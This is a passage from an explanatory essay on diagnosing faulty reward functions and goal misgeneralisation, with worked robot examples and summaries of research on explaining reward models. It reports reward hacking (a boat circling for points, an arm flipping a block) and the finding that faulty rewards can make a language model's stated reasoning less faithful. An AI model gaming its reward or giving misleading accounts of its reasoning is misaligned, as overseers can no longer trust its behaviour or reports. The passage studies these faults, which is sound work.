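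- **The practice office had no vase.** Both functions send the robot down the short route, so the designer had no reason to prefer one. The probability that the true penalty is 3 stays at 50 per cent.
- **The practice office had a vase.** If the true penalty is 3, writing 0 gives a true return of 6 − 3 = 3 and writing 3 gives 4, so the designer writes 0 with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^4)$, or 27 per cent. If the true penalty is 0, writing 0 gives 6 and writing 3 gives 4, so the figure is 88 per cent. The probability that the true penalty is 3 falls to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.88), or 23 per cent.

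The robot also has to plan with this uncertainty. After practice without a vase, the short route has an average return of (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5, which is higher than the long route's 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function it considers plausible. The short route's worst return is 3, so the robot takes the long one.

The experiments used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in testing. When the robot had a feature for lava, it avoided it reliably. It also did well when it received only 50 raw numbers for each square and nobody had defined lava. It did much worse when another program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The method then had to find weights on the raw numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on those categories, and work out how uncertain the weights were. The success with raw numbers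 is encouraging for detecting some side effects that designers did not represent, since raw sensor readings may contain traces of an object that their categories leave out.

Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a giant pot of gold. A harmless new carpet could keep the delivery robot out of the corridor. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to making the method useful.

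Explanations could supply those questions. A list of reward weights would show "vase broken: 0" whether the designer had judged the vase worthless or had never thought of it. Inverse reward design can identify which zeros are doubtful, but it can't resolve the doubt, because the written function contains no further evidence. Comparing the two routes gives the receptionist a question they can answer: this reward function comes from an office without vases, so should the robot break one to save two moves? For the same reason, an explanation of a reward function should include the settings in which it was tested.

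### A boat, a block and a coin

Reward hacking is easier to notice than a side effect because the task goes undone. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

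*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. A better reward function would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. In both cases, the reward function used the wrong concept, rewarding targets instead of progress and height instead of stacking.

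Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward function is good. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

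These programs all skilfully do the wrong thing, so a video can't show whether the reward function or the training needs repair. One robot, for example, trained in offices where every front desk had a red lamp. In a new office, the desk is 4 moves away and a red lamp is 3 moves away in another room. The robot goes to the lamp, predicting a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7, but receives −3. The table compares this robot with the boat, assuming the boat's program had learned accurate values.

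| Evidence | Boat (faulty reward function) | Lamp (faulty policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Circles skilfully | Drives straight to the lamp |
| Reward the program expects | High | High |
| Reward function applied to both behaviours | Circling beats finishing | The desk returns 6 and the lamp −3 |
| Reward received | About as expected | Far less than expected |

Only the last two rows distinguish the faults. Reward decomposition alone would mislead an engineer here, because it would show +10 for a delivery at the lamp and suggest that the reward function rewarded such deliveries. Scoring both behaviours with the written function, as Knox and colleagues do when they compare trips, correctly identifies the fault.

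Even values that look accurate may not describe the goal a program acts on. In Langosco and colleagues' program, the component that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that predicted reward had learned to value a particular location.

Success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program with the same fault still collected the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline program collected it in 55.5 per cent, so the faulty program probably collected most of those coins only because they were in its path.

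To find out what a program is pursuing, an engineer has to change the scene, for instance by moving the lamp. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier work showing that saliency maps are not enough for this. The experiments also need care. For example, the paper traces an apparent preference for an object's shape to the colour channel through which the program happened to detect its goal.

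A robot that keeps learning may correct a faulty policy by itself, because its reward will keep falling short of what it predicts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can take too long. In one experiment, a program that never stopped learning earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the program was still bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. It then cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

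Both faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. A robot could have a reward function that ignores vases and a policy that follows lamps, and fixing one would not fix the other.

### Explaining the rewards of language models

Developers often train chatbots with a learned reward function called a reward model. It gives each answer a single score, based on people's past choices between pairs of answers. An engineer can see that one answer scored higher than another but not why.

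*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the explainer, to suggest why a reward model scored one answer above another, such as "it breaks the solution into steps". An editing program then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A reason passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The explainer trains on these results to suggest reasons that pass. The table shows the share of reasons that passed for three reward models, with three reasons for each of 300 new pairs of answers.

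| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before this training | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on test results helped, but more than half the reasons still failed. Many of those presumably sounded convincing, which is a good argument for testing reasons before acting on them.

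The method also found six habits that RM-Mistral seemed to reward without good reason: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, sounding decisive, and stating uncertainty precisely. To correct these, the researchers added such habits to the worse answer in each training pair and retrained all three reward models to prefer the better answer. FsfairX's score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 77.8. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 74.8, so the explanations account for less than half of the gain.

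The omission problem can also affect reward models. If factual errors don't change a reward model's score, a method that explains differences in score won't reveal the omission. An engineer who suspected this could still use the editing test, by inserting an error and checking whether the score fell.

A bad answer may also have a cause in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, search for the human choices that led a reward model to favour it. They describe each choice by how the preferred answer's features differ from the rejected one's, and look for nearby choices whose weighted average matches the bad answer:

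$$\phi(\text{bad answer}) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\bigl(\phi(\text{preferred}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)\bigr), \qquad \sum_i \omega_i = 1,\ \ \omega_i \ge 0$$

Suppose the only features are politeness and padding, and a bad answer has values of 2 for politeness and 4 for padding. Two choices with differences of (1, 5) and (3, 3), each with a weight of one half, would explain it. In practice, the features are numbers from inside the reward model, and the method uses the closest match if no exact one exists. It then reverses the effect of those choices on the reward model and retrains the chatbot on the questions it answered badly.

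Liu and colleagues tested this on conversation and summarising tasks, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. On questions with unsatisfactory answers, the repaired models beat the originals in 69 to 81 per cent of comparisons. Across all 500 questions set aside for each task, they won 62 to 79 per cent, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some good answers may have become slightly worse. The improvement is only indirect evidence that the method found the right causes, because extra training on the badly answered questions might have helped anyway.

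### Explanations that an agent gives of itself

An engineer or a separate program works out all of these explanations from outside the agent, using rewards, Q-values, training records or altered inputs. Language models and some robots also write out their own reasons. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that training a language model on a faulty reward can make its stated reasoning less informative about what it has learned to do.

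Training shapes an agent's account of itself along with the rest of its behaviour, so the fault an engineer is looking for may also have distorted that account. But training doesn't change the written reward function, which gives 6 for the short route and 4 for the long one whatever the robot has learned.

Outside explanations based on a robot's Q-values can also be wrong, because Q-values are a product of training too. The lamp robot's Q-values were off by 10 points. An engineer can check them by comparing the predicted reward with the reward the robot receives. Reasons that the robot states need a similar check, such as removing the obstacle it cites and seeing whether its route changes.
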